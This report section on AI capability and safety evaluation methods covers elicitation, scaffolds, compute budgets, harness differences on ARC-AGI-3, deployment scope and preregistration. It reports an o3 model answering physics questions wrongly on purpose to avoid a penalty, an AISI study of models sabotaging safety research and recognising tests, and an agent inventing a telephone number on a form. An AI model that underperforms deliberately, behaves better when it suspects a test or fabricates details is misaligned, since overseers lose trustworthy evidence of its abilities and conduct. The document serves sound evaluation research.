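The EU's Code of Practice calls for both kinds of configuration. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the relevant rules in Appendix 3 of *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match the capabilities of likely misusers and how signatories expect people to use the model. They include changing the computing budget, scaffold, tools or prompts, and training the model further.

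Deception is on the list because a model may underperform deliberately. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would lead to a penalty. Reading the model's reasoning revealed the problem, which a larger budget would not have fixed.

One configuration will seldom represent both likely misusers and expected users. A criminal group with good programmers can build its own scaffold and pay for long runs, while most customers will use a chat window with the filters on. Likely misusers also vary in skill, and a test with an expert's scaffold would exaggerate what a lone beginner could do. An evaluator worried about beginners therefore needs another configuration.

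The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognises that risk depends on more than the model. Its opening principles tell developers to consider, as far as they can foresee them, the system's architecture, the software that others may build the model into, and the computing resources available when people use it. During development, companies can run lighter tests that need not use full elicitation or follow Appendix 3, but they must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market.

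AISI's teams elicited models in different ways and could not easily build on each other's results, so over two months AISI standardised the work with a checklist. Researchers first establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot. They improve the setup on one set of tasks and score it on another, since tuning a prompt on the test questions would inflate the score. They then look for and fix gross failures, check that the model can use its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. Everyone reports results in the same format and includes techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't try them again.

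AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers who differ in their skill at improving a model, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. It says some of this work still relies on craft and treats those parts of the checklist as evolving norms, so two careful teams could reach different estimates of the same model's limits.

### Answer formats and scaffolds in controlled tests

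*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest of the controlled experiments on scaffolds, tested everyday safety. Six models from six developers received the same questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and when to refuse a request. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the draft answer. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, works on each separately and combines the results.

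After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Much of the drop with map-reduce seems to have occurred because the software usually left the multiple-choice options out of the separate parts it gave the model. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. A developer who saw only the original drop might have retrained the model instead of fixing the scaffold.

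Individual results changed more than the averages, in both directions. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points on the same questions. The critic barely changed the overall safety score, but accuracy on bias questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer and rose slightly when it did not. The critic's instructions included looking for bias.

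Gringras then changed the wording of the review instructions but kept the number of steps the same. The most aggressive warnings about bias cut accuracy on 300 questions by 22 points for Mistral Large 2 and by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6. A developer who adds a review step to make a product safer could therefore end up with one that won't answer plain questions, depending on the model.

A separate experiment tested answer formats. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, for a total of 4,400 answers. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers.

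| Subject | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between the multiple-choice and open-ended formats, except on facts about AI, which had only ten questions. The format also changed the ranking. On resisting sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice with 57.1% to Opus 4.6's 42.1%, but Opus led in the open-ended version with 75.0% to 60.0%.

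The experiment can't separate the effect of the question format on these gaps from the effect of the marking. Software matched the multiple-choice answers against a key, but another AI model judged the open-ended ones, and it may have been more lenient or stricter. The scaffold study may also be biased, because Gringras built most of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the map-reduce drop was still 5.6 points, compared with 7.3 when it was included. None of the questions measured dangerous capabilities, for which the gaps might be larger or smaller.

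Scaffolds had larger effects in a study of practical tasks. The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a complete plan before carrying it out.

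On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points more with its best scaffold than with its worst, excluding runs that failed because of a software defect. The defect mainly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The 28-point figure is more relevant to what the model could do with working software. Someone deciding what to install that week would need the 14-point figure, because they would have encountered the same crashes.

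Neither figure completely isolates the scaffold's effect, because the simple loop had a different web tool from the other two and no text editor. All five models ran without their reasoning modes to save money, so the study doesn't show how much a scaffold adds to a model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points on the same questions. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

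The two studies probably differ so much because they used different tasks. A model can answer a short multiple-choice question without help, so a scaffold has little to add and may make performance worse. GAIA's questions require looking things up, so a scaffold that organises the search well can determine whether the model succeeds.

### How much computing to allow

Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens to keep costs down. Until late 2025, the limit mattered little in cybersecurity tests because models tended to get stuck early and extra tokens rarely helped. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that recent models kept improving up to the test's limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

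The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Each equal gain therefore takes about twice as many additional tokens as the last, and no budget is an obvious stopping point. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold in some safety policies. It cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely.

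An average run at the 50 million limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Evaluators need many tasks and repeated runs, so testing ten models on 71 tasks, five times each, would cost about $35,500 at the average price. An attacker with one target pays only for the attempts on that target. An evaluator who limits spending on each run can therefore have a smaller budget per task than a fairly ordinary criminal would.

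AISI researchers later extended the work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested six models on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added existing data from two sets of cyber tests. They allowed between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens, had software summarise earlier work when it grew too long, and let models submit answers repeatedly. Scores on advanced mathematics and on tasks in a computer terminal kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets, although the mathematics test had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

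AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has just written, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. In half of their runs outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues also told the model whether each answer was correct. A hacker gets that kind of feedback anyway, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but a patient asking a chatbot about chest pain can't tell it whether its answer is right. A score obtained with such feedback would therefore overstate how well a medical product works.

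A low token limit can also distort the measured pace of progress. Longer tasks need more tokens, so the limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of a large budget than older ones. AISI estimated time horizons like METR's for cyber tasks, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The best models' horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across models from the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

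Testing only at the largest budget is not enough, because low-budget results are informative about attackers with few resources, as McFadyen and colleagues note. They recommend publishing a curve of scores against the amount of computing used. A reader can then find the budget that fits the user they have in mind and see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. If it was, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

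### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking recent example comes from a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC-AGI-3 gives a player no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares a model's moves with those of human players. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, both on games that it keeps off the public list. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. (A harness is another name for a scaffold.)

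The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and running costs for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

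| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

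The two headline scores use different effort settings, but the gap is still 35.9 points when both harnesses use the maximum. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter cost less at every effort level. When a model has to work out a game afresh after each move, it repeats the same reasoning, which adds to the cost. Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter.

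ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with a competitor's score. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it, so 99.9% is a better guide to what an OpenAI customer could achieve with those features on. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface, which is a reason to keep the harder test even if few customers would use a model that way.

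Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that tests should let models keep their reasoning and condense their history, because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with these two settings enabled. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

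Some press coverage then compared scores from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. The gain is still large, but it is about 55 points instead of 92, so the mistake exaggerated it by about two-thirds.

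### Identical or best configurations

Anyone comparing several models must either give them all the same configuration or give each the best one available. If the prompts, tools and budget are the same, a difference in scores can't come from one team having worked longer on its prompts. Other evaluators can repeat the test, and a company can't raise its leaderboard position by tuning its scaffold. These are good reasons to use a common configuration in research on how models are improving.

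But a common configuration can favour one model over another. On GAIA's harder questions, the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a reviewer beat the simple loop for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. An evaluator who chose it as the common scaffold would have given Anthropic's models an unintended advantage. Similarly, an interface that discards a model's reasoning puts models trained to rely on that reasoning at a disadvantage.

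Using the best configuration for each model avoids that penalty and is closer to what serious users do. A company that buys a coding assistant will use the settings its supplier recommends, and an attacker will use whatever works. For a decision about danger, finding out what each model can do matters more than ranking the models fairly.

The "best" setup is only the best one anyone has found so far. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research and less on the others. If one model gets three weeks of tuning and another gets an afternoon, part of the difference in their scores reflects the extra staff time. Developers also know their own models better than outsiders do, and have more reason to keep tuning them.

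A reporting rule can serve both purposes. Evaluators would first run every model in a common configuration over the same wide range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for comparing generations of models. They would then report each model's best result, along with the settings used and the time spent on tuning, which should be about equal across models. Readers would compare models using the same type of result for each. Before releasing a model as a product, the developer would add a result for the planned release version with its safeguards on.

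Suppose model A scores 50% and model B 45% in the common configuration, but after a week's tuning each, A reaches 60% and B 70%. A researcher can say that A does better in the common configuration. A government preparing for misuse should plan around B's 70%, and would guard against the wrong model if it saw only the common scores. ARC Prize has adopted part of this rule and will publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses, but it does not specify how much tuning each provider may do.

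### Old and poorly described models in research papers

Most academic papers report too little for a reader to apply such a rule. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated a language model. It measured how far each tested model was behind the best one publicly available at the time, using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap among the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

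The headline figure depends heavily on estimated dates, because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Researchers who report their test dates may also be more careful to use recent models, or the estimated dates for the other papers may be too late. Either way, the typical paper was behind, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

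Only 21.2% of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. About half of all abstracts (52.5%, after a correction for classification errors) stated their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the study used a small, cheap model without reasoning, tools or web search. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns that reading only recent work does not prevent such misunderstandings, since a new preprint may test an old model.

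Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests that older models failed, and they don't claim that newer models would have passed them. An old result can also be what a reader needs, since a hospital that still uses a small model from 2024 should care more about that model's mistakes than about the latest model's abilities. The error is applying the result to a different system. To help prevent this, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist on which authors would record the model version and how they set it up, and they want journals to enforce it. They also ask funders to pay for access to current models, which may matter as much as the checklist if researchers test cheap models because they can't afford better ones.

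## Which tasks, users and settings the test represents

Evaluators should choose tasks based on a claim about how the system will be used, such as "this assistant helps an internet provider's customers fix their connection". Otherwise, they can record the model version and every setting and still test the wrong thing. For example, a developer might test an assistant on 500 medical exam questions when its customers mostly want help with invoices.

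### From a claim to a set of tasks

The evaluator begins by naming the users and their purposes. A customer with a broken router wants to get back online, while a call-centre worker wants a diagnosis to pass on to an engineer. They will describe the same fault differently, and the worker may notice a bad answer that the customer would follow.

The next step is to list the product's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. Intended uses are those the developer designs and sells the product for. Foreseeable misuses are those the developer doesn't intend but can expect from the way people behave, and many are innocent. One person may try to get a neighbour's account details out of the assistant, while another may ask in good faith whether it is safe to open the router's power supply. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse of general-purpose models are immature, so any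 such list will have gaps.

The evaluator can then sample tasks from records of real use or construct them. A random sample of the records lets the evaluator estimate the average success rate. For example, if the provider draws 400 requests at random from last month's records and the assistant handles 360 properly, its success rate for that month is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 93%.

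Deliberately hard cases help testers find failures. Testers might invent a customer who reports two faults at once or who lies about having restarted the router. If the assistant fails 40 of 100 such cases, the provider has 40 failures to investigate, but it can't conclude that 40% of customers will get bad answers, because the testers picked the cases for their difficulty. A more inventive team could have produced a higher failure rate.

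Random samples rarely catch rare failures. If the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 requests, a sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including an example. Yet a service that handles a million requests a year will give such advice about 100 times. Finding it takes less effort with hard cases.

To get a failure rate for a difficult category, the evaluator has to sample at random within it. Suppose 2% of requests involve electrical danger, so a general sample of 400 contains about eight. The evaluator could draw 200 more from that category and weight its results by its 2% share of requests. If the assistant fails 30% of the requests involving electrical danger and 9.6% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 9.6%, or about 10%.

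A new product has no records to sample, so evaluators must construct tasks or recruit people to try it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which 51 red teamers, who attack a system to expose its flaws, and 19 field testers tried seven applications in stand-in scenarios. For example, keeping television spoilers secret stood in for protecting privileged information. This is safe and cheap to test, but an application that keeps spoilers secret might still leak privileged information. For one application, field testers rated the risk at 5.00 out of 10, while expert annotators rated it at 3.58 on the same measure.

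A test built from real conversations can still be unrepresentative if the evaluator scores only part of each one. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, audited 16 benchmarks. One of them, WildBench, draws its tasks from over a million logged conversations but scores a single response to each task, so it can't show whether a model would recover from a misunderstanding later in the conversation. None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

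### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated vehicles use a standard method, the operational design domain (ODD), to limit what a test must cover. An ODD is the stated set of conditions in which designers intend an automated system to work. For driving, these include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent (*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026). For example, a robotaxi's ODD might be one city's streets in dry weather, excluding motorways.

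The same paper calls for test cases that cover every essential scenario in the design, while accepting that nobody can list every driving situation. Six road types, four kinds of weather, three light levels and five traffic densities already make 360 combinations. But evaluators can use the ODD to see which combinations matter and which of those the tests miss.

Narrow language products can have an ODD too. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the example of a dialogue application for troubleshooting internet connections, where a cake recipe is clearly outside the permitted inputs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to general AI systems, including models that handle several kinds of media. Road surfaces and weather are irrelevant to a chatbot, so the taxonomy would need new categories,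 including one for the users and other people involved with the system.

The developer of a general-purpose model can easily state the languages the model supports, the minimum age of its users, the tools it may use, and whether it may send an email or only draft one. Limits on subject matter are much harder to write. Limiting the model to "office work" does not clearly exclude medicine, because a personnel manager may ask for a summary of an employee's sick note, or an employee may want help writing to a manager about the side effects of a new drug.

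An ODD also needs enforcement. A driverless car can detect heavy rain and pull over. If a chatbot keeps answering questions outside its stated domain, the statement doesn't restrict its use, and users may never read it. A workable ODD seems possible for a product with a defined job and a way to decline other tasks. A complete ODD seems unachievable for the underlying model, which thousands of companies may build into different products.

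### Why conversations are hard to sample

Without firm limits on how a system is used, it is unclear what a random sample of test inputs should be drawn from. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that open-ended conversation has no ready-made distribution of inputs. An evaluator can define a mathematical distribution over possible messages, but this gives no reason to believe that future users' messages will follow it. What people type depends on their own choices, the interface, the work they are doing and the model's last reply.

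A model's replies affect what the user says next, which causes a problem for evaluators who reuse old conversations. Suppose a user reports a headache, the old model suggests a painkiller, and the user replies, "How many can I take?" A new model might have asked about other symptoms first. If the evaluator replays the user's second message anyway, the new model has to answer a question about a painkiller it might not have suggested. Scoring only the new model's first reply avoids this problem but leaves the rest of the conversation untested.

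Mukundan and colleagues accept that evaluators may be able to justify a test distribution for a bounded workflow. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise emergency records can sample last month's records and give reasons why next month's should be similar. Where evaluators cannot make such an argument, Mukundan and colleagues recommend testing specified scenarios and making narrower claims. They want regulators to require explicit boundaries on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, similar to an operational design domain (ODD).

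Their argument is stronger against guarantees than against sampling. A company with millions of conversations a day can sample last week's and estimate how often its assistant gave bad answers. That rate is a real average, and the company can estimate it again each week to see whether it changes. The difficulty is greatest before release, when the developer most needs to know how people will use the new product but has no record of its use.

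### One model under four system prompts

Mukundan and colleagues include the interface among the things that shape a conversation. The developer's own standing instructions, called the system prompt, shape it too. Vishwarupe and colleagues express the general point as a function:

behaviour in use = f(model, scaffolding, deployment context)

Scaffolding here includes the system prompt, memory, tools and interface, and context includes the users, task and supervision. For example, a medical product that makes the model ask about current drugs and allergies before recommending anything will behave differently from one that passes a patient's question straight to the same model.

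Vishwarupe and colleagues tested the idea on three models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, making 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out information needed for a good answer, and the other three were complete. Two outside coders scored the transcripts without seeing the system prompts. Among other things, they rated how well each answer helped the user check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the 12 incomplete questions.

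| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarify the request first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With the model held fixed, Claude went from giving an occasional caveat to scoring the maximum on all 12 questions under the last prompt. GPT-4o's average did not change. Llama's average was highest with the plain prompt, although the differences between its four averages could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The prompt that asked for a plan also raised Claude's score for letting users steer the work from 0 to 1.50, while Llama scored zero on that measure in all 60 of its transcripts.

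The Claude result convincingly shows that instructions can change this behaviour. It is less surprising than it sounds, because the prompt asked for stated assumptions and ways to check the answer, and the coders gave points for them. We can also infer little from it about how often the instructions would succeed. The questions weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%.

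The lack of any effect on GPT-4o is weaker evidence. In a sample conversation printed in the paper, which was not part of the blinded study, GPT-4o follows the checking prompt fully, so it is evidently able to. The coding also has limits. The coders scored all 180 transcripts twice, discussing their disagreements and tightening the definitions in between, and the paper reports the second set of scores. The blinding was incomplete, since an answer that ends with a list of checks reveals the system prompt. No users took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would have checked an answer.

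The study is a good reason for evaluators to test with the system prompt that customers will get, but it is much too small to predict how a given prompt will affect another model.

### Whether a model can tell a test from real use

A constructed task also has to seem real to the model. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the test does not represent how the model behaves in deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) checks the realism of simulations that AISI built to test whether a model working as a research assistant would sabotage safety research.

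AISI's simulations use a second model to play the human user and make up the output of software tools. AISI built them on Petri, an open-source program that often produced suspiciously convenient tools and unconvincing users. The team therefore studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, communicates with its model, and copied its tools and usual behavior.

To check the result, the researchers took records of real Claude Code sessions at their own institute, had a language model summarise each session as a task, and ran those tasks through the simulation. This produced real and simulated transcripts of similar work. They showed models one of each and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation.

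Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the models did worse than guessing. Because the tasks were similar on both sides of the comparison, the result suggests that the simulated users and tools contained few clues that they were simulated.

The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise as tests. In their reasoning, models often noted that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real coding sessions. Imitating the software better can't remove that clue, because ordinary work seldom offers a chance to undermine safety research. Souly and colleagues argue that a test could still be a fair guide if the same kinds of task came up in real use, since the model would then be equally suspicious in both. But they think models are probably not yet used for many of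 these high-stakes tasks, so nobody can check this directly.

The 62% figure applies to one organisation's coding work, and all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing two transcripts on request also differs from becoming suspicious during a task. Across the sabotage tests, the Opus 4.5 version said it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without its reasoning mode and 17.1% with it. Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise such scenarios more easily, so an evaluator would have to repeat the check for each new model.

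### Long tasks in the real world

Another way to make a test realistic is to run it in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for giving an agent a few long, messy tasks, usually with live services, and then reading its logs closely. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human.

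They argue that a task precise enough for software to grade is also precise enough for developers to train on, so a high score on an ordinary benchmark may not carry over to messier work. A low score may only be due to a fault in a web page, and an average score doesn't show the most an agent can do.

In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about how the agent handled the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had.

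Although the agent succeeded, the logs showed that it had made up a telephone number for Apple's form. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help. They think this may have encouraged it to make up the number. Apple also approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing.

One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 100%. Repeating such tests is expensive. The app trial cost about $1,000, and an Anthropic project in which agents built a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer) cost about $20,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of the trial's cost, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could cut the total by a factor of ten,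 but repeating the trial a hundred times would still mean sending a hundred test apps to Apple's reviewers.

Comparing agents is difficult even with a larger budget. With only a few runs, luck can affect the results more than the choice of agent does. The internet also changes, so an agent tested next year might find a published account of how this one succeeded. The task was also easier than it could have been, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objection and the agent never had to deal with a rejection.

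These weaknesses matter more for some claims than for others. An app store that wants to know whether agents could soon flood it with submissions learns a lot from one success, and Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about theirs four weeks before publishing. But one success is little help to a company that wants an agent to publish 50 apps a year and needs to know how many would succeed. Like a deliberately hard case, an open-world evaluation shows that something can happen but not how often.

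### An office assistant that people ask about their health

Suppose a developer sells a general assistant for office work and finds from its records that 3% of conversations are about the users' own health. A test of only the advertised office tasks would leave these conversations out. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 30 of them. If 5% of those 30 contained unsafe advice, that would be one or two conversations, which would hardly change the overall score.

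Medical questions need a separate test because the harm can be severe. Mukundan and colleagues describe a physician-led study by Draelos and colleagues that put 222 patients' questions to four public chatbots. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe. These figures show that the problem is worth measuring, but they don't estimate how often people get unsafe advice in routine use, so the developer can't multiply them by its own number of medical conversations.

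Testing a model alone on medical questions doesn't show how well people will do with its help. Mukundan and colleagues report an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Participants with a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, and the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. The models did well when tested alone, but some users left out information, the models misread what others wrote, and users didn't always follow good advice.

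The developer should therefore test two settings, office work and health. It can sample office tasks from its records. For health, it should sample medical conversations separately, have clinicians write test cases for emergencies that rarely appear in the records, and watch ordinary people use the assistant from their first question to their decision. Both tests should use the office product's system prompt, because an instruction to keep answers short may suit emails but discourage the model from asking about a patient's other drugs.

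A developer's claim that it never offered medical advice, and has told customers so, is less persuasive if the product answers medical questions. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limitation recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on what people do. A developer that does block medical questions would instead test whether the block works, whether it still lets a personnel manager summarise a sick note, and whether the product tells a user who mentions chest pain to get urgent help.

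People will ask an office assistant about law, tax, divorce and much else, and no developer can run a full study of each. Developers will therefore have to rank these uses by how common they are and how much harm a bad answer could do. Health would come near the top of most lists. A rare use with mild consequences may need only a few difficult test cases.

The developer shouldn't make that ranking alone, because it saves money and avoids a possible bad result with every setting it leaves out. Mukundan and colleagues would have the provider supply evidence of the system's capabilities and known limits, the deploying organisation justify using it locally, and a designated assessor examine whether the evidence supports that use. They recommend independent assessment where the consequences are severe, people contest the assumptions, or an institution's incentives threaten the review's credibility.

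According to Ho and colleagues, guidance from 2025 already requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI in conditions that reflect the real world before deploying it. They must also state the system's intended purpose in an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer inside the agency checks. These duties rest on executive guidance, so a later administration could withdraw them. Private buyers may have less power. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose draft licence for an AI product prohibited any "test or review" of it, until last-minute negotiations removed the clause.

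An employer that buys the office assistant knows its staff and can restrict what they use it for, but sees only its own small share of the usage. The developer may be the only party able to see that 3% of all conversations are medical. Someone who subscribes at home has no employer to test the product for them. A sensible division of the work would have the developer publish how people use the product and propose the settings to test, while an outside assessor with access to the same records could add to the list. For this product, the assessor should include clinicians, and the developer should not be able to remove health from the list just because the advertisements mention only office work.

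## Fixing the scope before or after the evaluation

A developer who leaves health questions out of an evaluation before testing may only be saving money, but one who drops them after seeing a bad score is hiding a result. Readers can't tell which happened unless the evaluator wrote down and dated the scope, outcomes and analysis before seeing any results. Researchers call this prespecification, or preregistration when they file the plan where others can check it.

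### How seeing the results changes the choices

The invented company whose assistant helped 40% of its users succeed could report a gain of 20, 5 or 2 percentage points, depending on the comparator. It would not know which figure it would get if it had to choose the comparator before the trial. Choosing afterwards would let it report the 20-point gain to buyers and the 2-point gain to a regulator, with a sensible reason for each choice.

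Luck makes this worse. Suppose a product has no real advantage, but its developer can choose among three comparators, three task sets and two scoring rules, which gives 18 possible results. If each result had an independent 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck, the chance of at least one such result would be about 60%. In practice the results would share data, so the chance would be lower, but still above the 5% that a reader who saw only the published result would assume.

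Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, list several ways a developer can make its own system look good. It can report only the benchmarks on which the system does well, test the system on data it was trained on, compare it with rivals only when the comparison is favourable, or pick the metric that makes it look best. They also examined recent system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models, from some of the largest companies. They found very little about why the developers chose those benchmarks or whether they had run others without reporting them. Developers usually justified a benchmark by its popularity.

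The scoring rule alone can change a conclusion. In the scaffold study, Gringras used an AI judge to decide which answers were refusals. The simpler method of searching for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Gringras also listed 29 analytic choices that a researcher could have made differently, and calculated the main results under 18 combinations of three of them. Publishing the results for every combination helps when there is no strong reason to prefer one, because readers can see whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

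### What to write down first

The table shows what a plan might contain for an invented trial of whether a coding assistant helps unskilled people break into computer networks.

| Item | Example entry | What the developer could do later without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | People with web search and all AI models available on 1 March | Switch to whichever group makes the gain look smallest |
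| Configuration | A named model version, 50 million tokens per task, safeguards off, then a second test of the release version | Report only the test with safeguards on |
| Tasks | 60 listed tasks | Drop the tasks on which the assistant helped most |
| Outcome | Share of tasks completed within eight hours | Count only people who complete every task |
| Exclusions | Leave out people who never log in, and keep everyone else in the group they were assigned to | Remove successful participants as "unusually skilled" |
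| Decision rule | Delay release if the gain exceeds 5 points, or if the trial can't rule out a gain of 10 | Decide that a gain of 7 points is small after all |

A plan without the last row leaves the developer free to release the product whatever the result. The rule also has to cover an inconclusive result, because a developer that promised to delay release only after a significant increase in risk could avoid a delay by running a trial too small to detect one.

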